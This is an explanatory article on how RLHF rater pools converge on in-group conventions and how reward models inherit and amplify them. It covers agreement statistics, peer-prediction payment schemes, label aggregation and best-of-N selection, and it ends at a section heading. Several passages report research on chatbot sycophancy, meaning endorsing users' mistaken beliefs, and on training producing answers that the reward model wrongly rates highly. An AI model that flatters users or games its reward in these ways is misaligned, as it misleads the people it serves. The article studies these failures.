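# How groups of raters develop their own conventions, and how reward models learn them

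## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's judgments of a language model's answers to train the model, which may power a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore pay people to compare answers, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer those people would pick. The reward model can score far more answers than anyone could read, and developers use the scores to adjust the language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and AI systems make many of the comparisons that people once made. Developers have not made public how they divide that work between people and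 AI for the latest models.

The people who compare answers are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. Those who work on one project, under the same written guidelines and the same reviewers, form a rater pool. Besides reporting what they like, raters apply criteria such as "helpful" or "harmful" as the guidelines define them. Reviewers correct them, and raters who stray too far can lose the work. This pressure may lead a pool to use these words differently from outsiders, and a reward model trained on the pool's labels would learn that usage too.

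### One pair of answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the labels were made for NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, released in March 2025. The researchers took prompts from public logs of real conversations with chatbots and had two different models, out of a set of 17, answer each one. Two outside companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but raters could declare both answers invalid. Each rater also wrote a sentence or two of justification.

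In an invented example, a user asks for a short program and gets two working answers, one with bare code and the other with a comment on every step. Under the guidelines, raters of code were to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria. Four raters give −1, +2, +2 and +3, where the negative rating favors the bare code. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that were closest together, averaged them and rounded the result, so the −1 is discarded and the label becomes +2. They dropped a pair if any rater had called both answers invalid, or if even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. Each remaining preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

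Raters usually get a good deal of instruction before they produce such labels. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches. The early weeks go largely to calibration, which is training and feedback meant to make raters judge alike, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. Many projects also use gold items, which are test items whose answers the researchers have set in advance. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *BeaverTails* (2023), two projects on the safety of chatbot answers, both required raters to score at least 90% on a test graded against the researchers' own answers before they could start.

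Once the ratings are in, project teams check their quality. The Safe RLHF researchers sampled at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. The BeaverTails researchers rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks, and the data company urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. For *AEGIS* (2024), a content moderation project, the leads re-examined at least 15 of every 100 items and sent each rater corrections with reasons that referred to the guidelines. They also held compulsory group training about every two weeks and kept an FAQ sheet up to date. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, reviewers made spot checks, and when a high proportion of items was discarded, they considered whether the prompts were poor or the raters unready.

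*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists agreement measures and gold items as the standard ways to estimate rating quality, and retraining and filtering as the standard ways to improve it. These methods make raters more like one another, and also more like the researchers when the researchers supply the gold answers and corrections.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

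P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

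Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each preference pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss is therefore lower when the model scores the raters' choice higher, and highest when the model confidently disagrees with them, but it has no term for helpfulness or truth.

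If raters pick the commented program in 90% of pairs that are otherwise equal, the loss is smallest when comments add about 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) to a program's score. If they pick it in only 60% of such pairs, comments add about 0.4. The more uniformly a pool of raters applies a rule, the more the rule affects the scores, whether or not it is a good rule. Wang and colleagues used a variant that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a +3 counts three times as much as a +1.

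These labels differ from the answers in a mathematics dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to give more answers like those that scored well. Later chatbots followed the method used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt, and the reward model's training set held some 33,000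 prompts. During the final training, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the chatbot moved far from its starting point, because too much training on the score teaches a chatbot to give answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

Reward models strongly influence the chatbots trained with them. When Wang and colleagues used one of their reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot from Meta, the chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. For *Llama 2* (2023), an earlier Meta model, people applying the company's guidelines made more than a million comparisons, and the reward model could then score new responses in their place. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers,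 rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Since no answer key exists for most questions of helpfulness, project managers lean on inter-rater agreement, that is, how often raters in one pool give the same judgment. The raw percentage flatters, because two people who accept most of what they see will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. Imagine two raters who each judge the same 100 answers acceptable or not:

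| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, each accepts 70, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each had accepted 70 at random, both would be expected to accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both to reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance alone gives agreement of 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 if each comparison is treated as a choice between two equally likely options.

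Agreement between raters in HelpSteer3-Preference was 0.89, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict recruitment and partly to their filtering, which removed outlying ratings and contentious pairs before they measured agreement.

Kappa measures reliability, which is whether the ratings are reproducible. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose the two raters in the table learn from a reviewer that any answer with a disclaimer counts as acceptable. They may now agree on 95 answers out of 100, which would raise kappa even though they are using "acceptable" to mean "has a disclaimer".

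Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They warn that raters can agree while misreading a concept or following ambiguous instructions in the same way. Several interviewees knew this but still pursued high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, in which raters label pupils' engagement with high agreement but the AI trained on their labels misses pupils who are quietly engaged. Checking validity requires information from outside the pool of raters. One candidate is cross-pool agreement, the chance-corrected rate at which raters from two pools judge the same items alike. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found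 two panels that were each reliable but not interchangeable.

### What counts as an in-group convention

An in-group convention is a way of applying a criterion that raters in a pool share but that differs from the criterion's ordinary meaning. The ordinary meaning is how competent speakers would understand and apply the criterion if they had never encountered the pool's guidelines or reviewers. For example, a pool might come to mark an answer "harmful" whenever it names a dose of medicine, even a correct dose that the user needs. Other causes could produce the same label on a given answer, and they require different responses.

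If one rater has a private rule about doses, colleagues disagree with that rater on the items the rule covers, kappa falls a little, and a filter like NVIDIA's removes the odd ratings. Once the rest of the pool shares the rule, the same filter removes the ratings of the one person who still uses "harmful" in the ordinary way, and the agreement numbers look the same as in the first case.

Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, are easier to deal with than conventions. They fall in both directions, so combining several raters' votes mostly cancels them. Combining votes doesn't cancel a convention, because it pushes every vote the same way.

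Raters may also have had the preference before they joined the project. People who already distrusted medical advice from machines would have marked doses as harmful from their first day. The OpenAI raters who favoured answers with a US suicide-hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries, may also have started with that preference. A shared prior preference and a convention can look identical in the finished labels, and the reward model learns either one. Telling them apart requires knowing how the same raters judged before their training, or how similar people judge without it. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and how repeated labelling shifts a person's preferences.

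Finally, the developer may have wanted the rule. If the guidelines define any mention of a dose as harmful, the raters are using "harmful" as a technical term, much as lawyers use "negligence". The guidelines for the code ratings in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, made comments and style part of what counts as a good answer. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on those ratings alone picked the right answer in only 54.8% of the coding pairs in the JudgeBench benchmark, where chance would give 50%. They suspect that the benchmark counts only correctness, whereas their raters had instructions to look for more. If so, the low score reflects a difference in definitions, not raters drifting from the guidelines.

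An intended definition is hard to distinguish from a convention when the rules are unwritten. When OpenAI's researchers settled an edge case in the chat room, the ruling reflected their intention even if it was never added to the guidelines. But when raters infer a habit from which of their ratings are corrected, it may be one that nobody intended.

HelpSteer3-Preference also contains a possible convention in the strict sense. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, with scores peaking near −2 and +2, while the scores from Translated's raters clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have "explicitly or implicitly" trained its raters to judge more strongly, in which case "better" meant something different in the two pools. But Translated's raters worked on different, multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and so have produced answers of more equal quality.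 The two pools did not rate the same items, so the figures are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

Harvey and colleagues sort the sources of labelling problems into five categories: error, where a rater does not follow the instructions; ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer; impossibility, where the item contains too little information; subjectivity, where the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs; and identity, where the wrong kind of rater did the work. A convention fits none of these neatly. It often begins as ambiguity, when the guidelines leave a gap and the pool of raters settles on one way to fill it. Ambiguity normally shows up as low agreement, but agreement is high once the raters fill the gap in the same way.

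### When a convention is an error

Researchers can try to measure raters' departures from ordinary meaning, but whether a departure is also a mistake depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The pool's rule about doses is then an error only if the designers would reject it, regardless of what the public means by "harmful", and the designers may overrule their raters freely. Under this model, it makes sense for designers to write the gold items and to remove raters who diverge too much. Coyne places InstructGPT here because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly by how well the applicants agreed with them.

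On the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack, so the designers cannot dismiss a judgment just because they dislike it. Whether a convention is an error depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether naming doses injures people, the rule is wrong to the extent that it tracks injury badly, and a pool of pharmacists with an unusual usage might be right when everyone else is wrong. If the question is what the community regards as harmful, an in-group convention is an error almost by definition, because raters are supposed to report the community's usage and the convention departs from it. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as a case of the evidence model, because the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. The researchers also kept a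 channel for discussing hard cases, which in Coyne's view made the raters' judgments less independent.

Under the authority model, raters act like a small legislature. Their decisions are binding because they are a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers have delegated part of the decision to them. Within reason, they may decide what "harmful" will mean for the chatbot. If they reached a rule about doses by themselves, it would not be an error, even if the designers didn't expect it and it departed from the dictionary definition. The rule would be faulty if raters adopted it because reviewers corrected them or removed dissenters. They would then not be independent, and on Coyne's account their authority requires independence.

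Few paid rater pools could claim authority in this sense, because nobody selected them as a sample of the public. The 90% tests in Safe RLHF and BeaverTails suggest the extension model, though a phrase like "human preferences" may give readers a different impression. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between description and design misattribution, and warns that developers can use it to shift responsibility for a chatbot's behaviour onto raters who did not make the final decisions.

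Coyne advises against running every judgment through one pipeline. Tone can follow the designers' taste, people who reflect the community should judge offensiveness, and factual evidence should determine a medication dose. In practice, raters seldom learn which kind of judgment they are supposed to make. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgment or community standards.

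## Theory: why raters converge and why more data does not remove a shared convention

Raters can come to share their own use of a word without anyone planning it, and a reward model trained on their labels can keep that use however large the dataset grows. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, explains how raters converge. Statistics explains why more data doesn't remove the convention. Both explanations rest on assumptions about what raters know and want, and neither establishes how closely real raters fit those assumptions.

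### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

The standard account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a work of philosophy that drew on game theory. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls it arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to match and can match them in more than one way. The 2026 paper gives greetings as an example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as everyone in the group does the same.

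For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem. People in the group follow it, expect one another to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. Some alternative would also have worked if everyone had followed it instead, so every convention is partly arbitrary. A convention can form without anyone proposing it, because people often repeat whatever worked last time or pick the option that stands out, expecting others to do the same.

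Lewis treated language use as a coordination problem. English speakers care more about understanding one another than about which sound stands for which idea, and "harmful" has its ordinary meaning because they all expect each other to use it that way. A rater pool is a smaller group of speakers with its own reasons to coordinate, so a rater can competently use "harmful" one way at work and another way at home.

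Raters and reviewers have unequal power, unlike two people working out how to greet each other. A reviewer can cost a rater money, but a rater can't do the same to a reviewer, so the rater does most of the adjusting. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, described the same incentive in ordinary firms. Using subjective evaluations to reward effort gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest.

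### How audits strengthen a convention

Suppose the rule about doses has begun to spread among a pool's reviewers. On doubtful items, which here are answers that name a correct dose, the reviewers apply this convention 60% of the time and the ordinary meaning the other 40%. A rater who always follows the convention therefore passes 60% of the audits on these items, compared with 40% for a rater who always follows the ordinary meaning. Switching to the convention raises that pass rate by 20 percentage points, whatever the rater privately thinks about doses.

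Even when doubtful items are a small part of the work, they can determine which raters keep their jobs. Suppose a tenth of all items are doubtful, and every rater passes 95% of the audits on the rest. If raters who follow the convention pass 60% of the audits on doubtful items and other raters pass 40%, their overall pass rates are 91.5% and 89.5%. Only the raters who follow the convention would meet a pass mark of 90%, the figure Safe RLHF used for batches of labels.

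Raters can learn the convention from corrections without knowing the reviewers' percentages. After a rater gets feedback on 25 doubtful items, there is about an 85% chance that most of it favoured the convention. Suppose all the raters adapt, and each month the project replaces a tenth of its reviewers with experienced raters from the pool. The share of doubtful items on which reviewers apply the convention then rises from 60% to 64% after one month and to 86% after ten. By then, a rater who keeps to the ordinary meaning passes only 14% of the audits on those items.

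If the share had started below the tipping point of 50%, at 40% for example, raters would have gained by using the ordinary meaning, and the share would have fallen. Either usage could become the pool's convention in Lewis's sense, and even the choice of the first few reviewers could decide which one does.

This model assumes that raters care only about passing. A rater who would give up 30 percentage points of pass rate on doubtful items to answer honestly keeps doing so until the reviewers' share exceeds 65%. Such raters slow the drift, and enough of them can stop it, but a strict pass mark removes them. The model also assumes that reviewers rely only on their own reading of "harmful". If they instead look up each dose and correct raters by what it would do to a patient, raters converge on the medical facts. If reviewers must follow gold items that the researchers wrote, the gold items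 fix the reviewers' share, and raters converge on the researchers' reading, whether or not it is correct.

### When people earn points for agreeing

Some systems have no reviewer and reward people simply for giving the same answer. The best-known is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004 to collect labels for images. Two randomly paired players who cannot communicate see the same image and type words for it. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and the word becomes a label. By July 2008, at least 200,000 players had produced over 50 million labels.

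Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, modelled a round as two decisions. Each player chooses how much effort to make, then the order in which to type the words that come to mind. With low effort, only the most common words that fit the picture come to mind. If players want to match as early as possible, making low effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Jain and Parkes proved this for every distribution of word frequencies except one where all words are equally common. Low effort is also the best reply to a partner who makes high effort, so one player's high effort gives the other no reason to try harder.

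Real players behaved much like this. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) wrote a program that played Google's version of the game without access to the pictures. It guessed from the "off-limits" words, labels that earlier players had given to the same picture. The program matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of those that had at least one off-limits word. The labels could all have been correct, since a picture of an oak does show a tree, but a match did not prove that both players had looked at the picture.

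Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, studied the general case, in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. They proved that such schemes have an equilibrium in which people report common knowledge: what both of them know, both know that the other knows, and so on. In that equilibrium, someone who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because their partner may not know woodcocks. A pharmacist in a rater pool would have the same reason to withhold their specialist judgment about a dose.

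Waggoner and Chen also give an example in which both players end up giving an answer that each may know is false. Their example uses abstract symbols, but its numbers fit two raters well. Suppose 40% of answers are harmless, 35% are subtly harmful and 25% are blatantly harmful. An expert recognises all the harmful answers but can't tell which ones a lay person would notice. A lay rater notices only blatant harm. Each scores a point when their verdicts match.

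An honest lay rater says "harmful" for the blatant cases and "harmless" for everything else, because an answer without blatant harm is harmless 53% of the time. When the expert sees a harmful answer, they know there is a 58% chance that the harm is subtle and the lay rater will say "harmless". So the expert scores better by saying "harmless" too. Once the expert always says "harmless", the lay rater does best by always saying it as well, even about a blatantly harmful answer. The two now agree on every item and are wrong about 60% of them.

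The outcome depends on what people are asked to report. Waggoner and Chen proved that when people report an average, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance between their answers, the same chain of reasoning leads to common knowledge instead. This is not guaranteed when people choose the most likely category. The difference is a small argument for graded ratings over yes-or-no verdicts, although real raters seldom reason through so many steps.

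*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) finds that a scheme that rewards agreement can also fail when raters start with a sensible rule. In rating terms, a developer asks raters to mark an answer "helpful" if their impression of it exceeds 0.1, where the average impression is 0. Each impression is the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal part, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should say "helpful". But part of that impression may come from personal taste, and the chance that a colleague's impression also exceeds 0.1 is only about 48.5%, so a rater rewarded for agreement does better to say "not helpful".

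When the raters closest to the bar switch, the pool's actual bar rises, to 0.13 and then 0.16 in the researchers' illustration, and the next raters above it face the same choice. Eventually everyone says "not helpful" about everything. A bar set below the average drifts down until everyone says "helpful". A bar exactly at the average would hold, but any small disturbance would set it moving. Projects that combine agreement with gold items and audits keep some answers from drifting, so a partial drift seems more likely there than a total collapse, on the kinds of item that the gold answers don't cover.

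### Payment schemes designed in reply

The remedy for the ESP game was to award more points for rare words. Jain and Parkes showed that if players prefer rarer matches, typing the most common words first becomes a losing strategy, and high effort can be an equilibrium when word frequencies follow the usual English pattern. Raising the score by a constant amount from each word to the next rarer one is enough. Robertson and colleagues suggested awarding points in proportion to how surprising a label is given the labels already present. Google varied its scores between 50 and 150 points, but they followed word frequency so loosely that a program playing for points and one playing for matches would have typed the same word first 95% of the time.

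Rarity is a poor guide to whether an answer is harmful. Researchers on peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, have looked for more general rules. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the original version has equilibria in which everybody gives the same fixed report, and that telling the truth typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium. For yes-or-no reports, they modified it so that telling the truth generally pays most.

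In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed another approach, which uses many items at once. It pays two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts a penalty for how often their reports would match on unrelated items. Raters who call everything harmful match 100% of the time in both cases, so the penalty cancels the payment and they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to more than two categories. Under its payment rule, no equilibrium pays more than truthful reporting, and any strategy that ignores the item pays strictly less.

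Like Cohen's kappa, the subtraction corrects for chance agreement but cannot distinguish a shared convention from honest judgement. Suppose that half of all answers carry a disclaimer, and that two raters call an answer acceptable exactly when it does. They agree on 100% of shared items and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns 0.50 per item. Two honest raters who also accept half the answers, but agree on only 80% of shared items, each earn 0.30. This does not contradict the theorem about truthful reporting, which covers only the information in its model, because the model does not include the disclaimer. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of graders who base their marks on the first word of an essay and so collect the highest possible payment. They consider such behaviour impossible to rule out fully.

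Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved a more basic limit. Suppose raters secretly swap the labels, for example by writing "harmful" for harmless and the reverse, but otherwise report honestly. In a large class of schemes, truth-telling can never pay strictly more than a set of such relabelled equilibria. Their own scheme pays truth-telling as much as any relabelling and more than every other symmetric equilibrium, which is about as much as one could ask of a scheme that uses only the labels.

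Later designs still have this problem. The prediction markets in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) keep an equilibrium in which all participants give the same empty report. Waggoner and Chen had already shown that, without a way to verify answers, it is virtually impossible to design a scheme free of such equilibria, and that no scheme can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about what people know. Frongillo and colleagues found that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme these empty equilibria become unstable in many cases, but the threshold for "helpful" then often settles at a single point, whatever the developer announced. They propose asking raters for three or four levels and converting them to two afterwards, so that the developer can choose among several stable thresholds. This restores some control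 over how strict raters are, but they can still be strict about the wrong thing.

These results are about people who work out their best replies. Laboratory experiments on groups are better evidence of whether ordinary people settle on conventions in this way. But the theory does show that paying raters to agree is not enough to bring them to the ordinary meaning.

### Inferring true labels from several raters

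A project that cannot prevent disagreement can try to correct for it afterwards. The usual tool is a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It posits one true class for every item, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and gives every rater a table of error rates: how often this person says "harmless" about a harmful item, and how often "harmful" about a harmless one. Nobody knows the true classes or the error rates in advance, so a computer estimates each from the other, in steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

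1. Begin with a guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate every rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the guess.
3. Recompute the probability of each class for every item, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

This works well for correcting individual raters' quirks. If one rater calls far too many things harmful, the procedure detects the pattern and gives that rater's "harmful" labels less weight. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three raters per item who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88% of the correct labels, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

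It relies on the assumption that raters err independently once the true class is fixed. In symbols, for votes J₁ to J_K and a true label Y:

P(J₁, …, J_K | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(J_K | Y)

Agreement is so persuasive because independent votes multiply the odds. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time, and harmful and harmless items are equally common. One vote that an item is harmful makes the odds 4 to 1. Three votes make them 64 to 1, and ten make them about a million to one. But if all ten votes come from one shared rule that is right 80% of the time, the odds are still 4 to 1, because the last nine votes add no information.

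Suppose five raters label 1,000 answers, 100 of which mention a correct dose. Four raters mark all 100 as harmful. The fifth uses "harmful" in its ordinary sense, as outsiders do, and marks none of them. All five agree on the other 900 answers and call 200 of them harmful, so the majority vote labels 300 answers harmful in total. If the calculation takes the majority labels as its first estimate of the correct ones, the four raters have made no mistakes and the fifth has missed 100 of the 300 harmful answers. The next round therefore gives the four even more weight relative to the fifth, and the calculation settles on their labels.

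*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found something similar in two datasets of safety ratings. The model treated legitimate disagreement by a minority of raters as incompetence and concentrated its probability on "unsafe". The disagreement may not have come from a convention, since people may simply differ about safety, but a method that assumes one true class can't represent either possibility. Collecting more items doesn't necessarily help. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when quality is a matter of degree, the error of a model with a few fixed classes can't fall below a certain level, because its estimates converge on the values that best fit the ratings, which need not be the values that best recover quality.

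More raters may not help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies AI judges, which share mistakes because they share training data. It constructs cases in which each judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes shift together to the wrong verdict. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges vote, while a method that accounts for how the judges' errors are linked becomes almost perfect as judges are added.

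This correction depends on knowing how the raters are linked. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the links from data and improved on the older methods in three real tasks, so partial dependence is often detectable. But when a whole pool follows one convention, there may be nothing to detect. Its labels are the same as those excellent raters would give if "harmful" really did mean "mentions a dose", so no calculation on the labels alone can distinguish the two cases.

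### Why the reward model keeps the convention

A simple model shows how a convention passes from labels into scores. Let the score that best predicts the raters' choices be

r = u + 0.5c

where u is the quality of an answer in the ordinary sense and c is the amount of some feature that the pool's convention favours, such as cautionary wording. Both are in units of one standard deviation, so each has a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. Raters give the feature half as much weight as quality.

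If two answers are equally good but one is more cautious by one unit, their scores differ by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the more cautious answer then wins with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 62%, whereas without the convention it would win 50% of the time. The observed win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 such comparisons and half a point with 10,000. The larger dataset therefore estimates the 62% more precisely but does not bring the estimate closer to 50%.

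Asking more raters about each pair makes the votes more decisive, but the convention still counts for about half as much as quality. If five raters judge independently and the majority decides, the cautious answer wins 72% of the time, which widens the score gap from 0.5 to about 0.95. The gap from a one-unit advantage in quality also widens, from 1 to 1.95.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Even with infinite data and no limit on what it can represent, a reward model will tilt towards answers that agree with the user if raters do, because it is trained to reproduce their preferences. The proof does not depend on the feature being agreement, so it applies equally to cautionary wording.

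Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar arithmetic to a different possible cause. They hypothesize, without direct measurements, that distressing work shifts what raters prefer. If the shift affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of picking a certain style by 15 points, that style's overall share of picks rises from 50% to 53%. Averaging does not remove a shift in one direction, even when raters judge independently. Correlation between raters does not change the size of the shift, but it makes the dataset less informative than it looks. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among raters of chatbot answers.

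### How optimisation amplifies it

Selecting answers by their scores raises the feature well above its usual level. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the one with the highest score is kept. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between c and r is 0.5 / √1.25, or about 0.45, so picking the best of 16 by r raises c by an average of 1.77 × 0.45, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The average selected answer then has more of the feature than 79% of ordinary answers.

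| Answers to choose from | Average rise in quality (u) | Average rise in the feature (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 2.53 | 1.26 |

The problem is easy to miss because quality rises throughout, so a developer who compares the chatbot before and after will see real improvement. But choosing from the same 16 answers by quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77 instead of 1.58 and left the feature unchanged.

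Training the chatbot on the scores has a similar effect. The weaker the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the harder the training pushes towards high scores. If β is the strength of that push, then in the ideal case training raises average quality by β and the average amount of the feature by 0.5β, so a push of 1.6 has about the same effect as picking the best of 16. In this model, both averages rise without limit as β grows.

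Shapira and colleagues proved that the direction of change depends on the covariance between a feature and the reward. Training makes a feature more common when, among the answers the chatbot already gives, those with the feature tend to score higher. To test this, they sorted prompts by whether public reward models favoured agreeing with a user's false belief, as they did on about 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. This supports the claim that a reward model's preference carries over to the chatbot, but it doesn't show where the reward models got that preference.

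### What changes when the assumptions fail

The numbers above assume that every rater gives the feature the same weight. If only half follow the convention and the rest are indifferent to the feature, the cautious answer wins 56% of equal-quality comparisons, and the gap in score falls from 0.50 to about 0.25. Adding raters helps only if they come from a different pool. An equally large pool with the opposite convention, for example, would cancel the effect, since 62% and 38% average to 50%.

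A second assumption is that the weight is the same for every pair of answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare but lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that cautious answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but lose 99% of the time in the tenth, where the caution hides something the user urgently needs. On average, the reward model scores cautious answers slightly lower, so light training would reduce caution overall. With stronger training, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, and caution can increase instead.

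Quality and the feature may also be correlated, although they are independent in the model. If their correlation is −0.5, so that more cautious answers tend to be lower in quality, picking the best of 16 doesn't raise caution at all. But picking by quality alone would have lowered caution by 0.88 standard deviations. The convention offset that fall, and an audit that looked only for an increase would miss its effect. Where the correlation is positive, part of any increase in caution comes from selecting better answers. Quality falls only if raters weight the feature more heavily than quality and the two have a strong negative correlation. With a weight of 2 and a correlation of −0.6, for instance, harder selection makes answers worse.

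A reward model can learn a shared preference only if it can detect the feature that raters favour. If raters favour whichever answer appears on the left of the screen, a model that scores each answer separately cannot learn this, and the preference acts as noise. The Bradley-Terry formula may also fit the raters' choices poorly. Shapira and colleagues proved that a bias still carries over to the reward model if it is large enough compared with the average error of the fit, but a small bias might not.

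The assumption of a normal distribution matters mainly at the extremes. Many features are either present or absent, and these have a ceiling. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers carry a disclaimer, and c is +1 for those and −1 for the rest. A training push of 1.6 then raises the share with a disclaimer to 83%. If nearly all or nearly none of the answers start with one, there is little variation to select from, so moderate training changes little.

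Finally, the calculation assumes that the learned score alone picks the winner, and that developers did not want the feature. If they add a separate score of equal weight that measures u directly, as automatic tests can for some kinds of program, picking the best of 16 raises the feature by 0.43 standard deviations instead of 0.79. If the developers wrote the preference for caution into the guidelines, the arithmetic is the same, but the 62% is a result they intended.

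## Experiments on groups and on rater training

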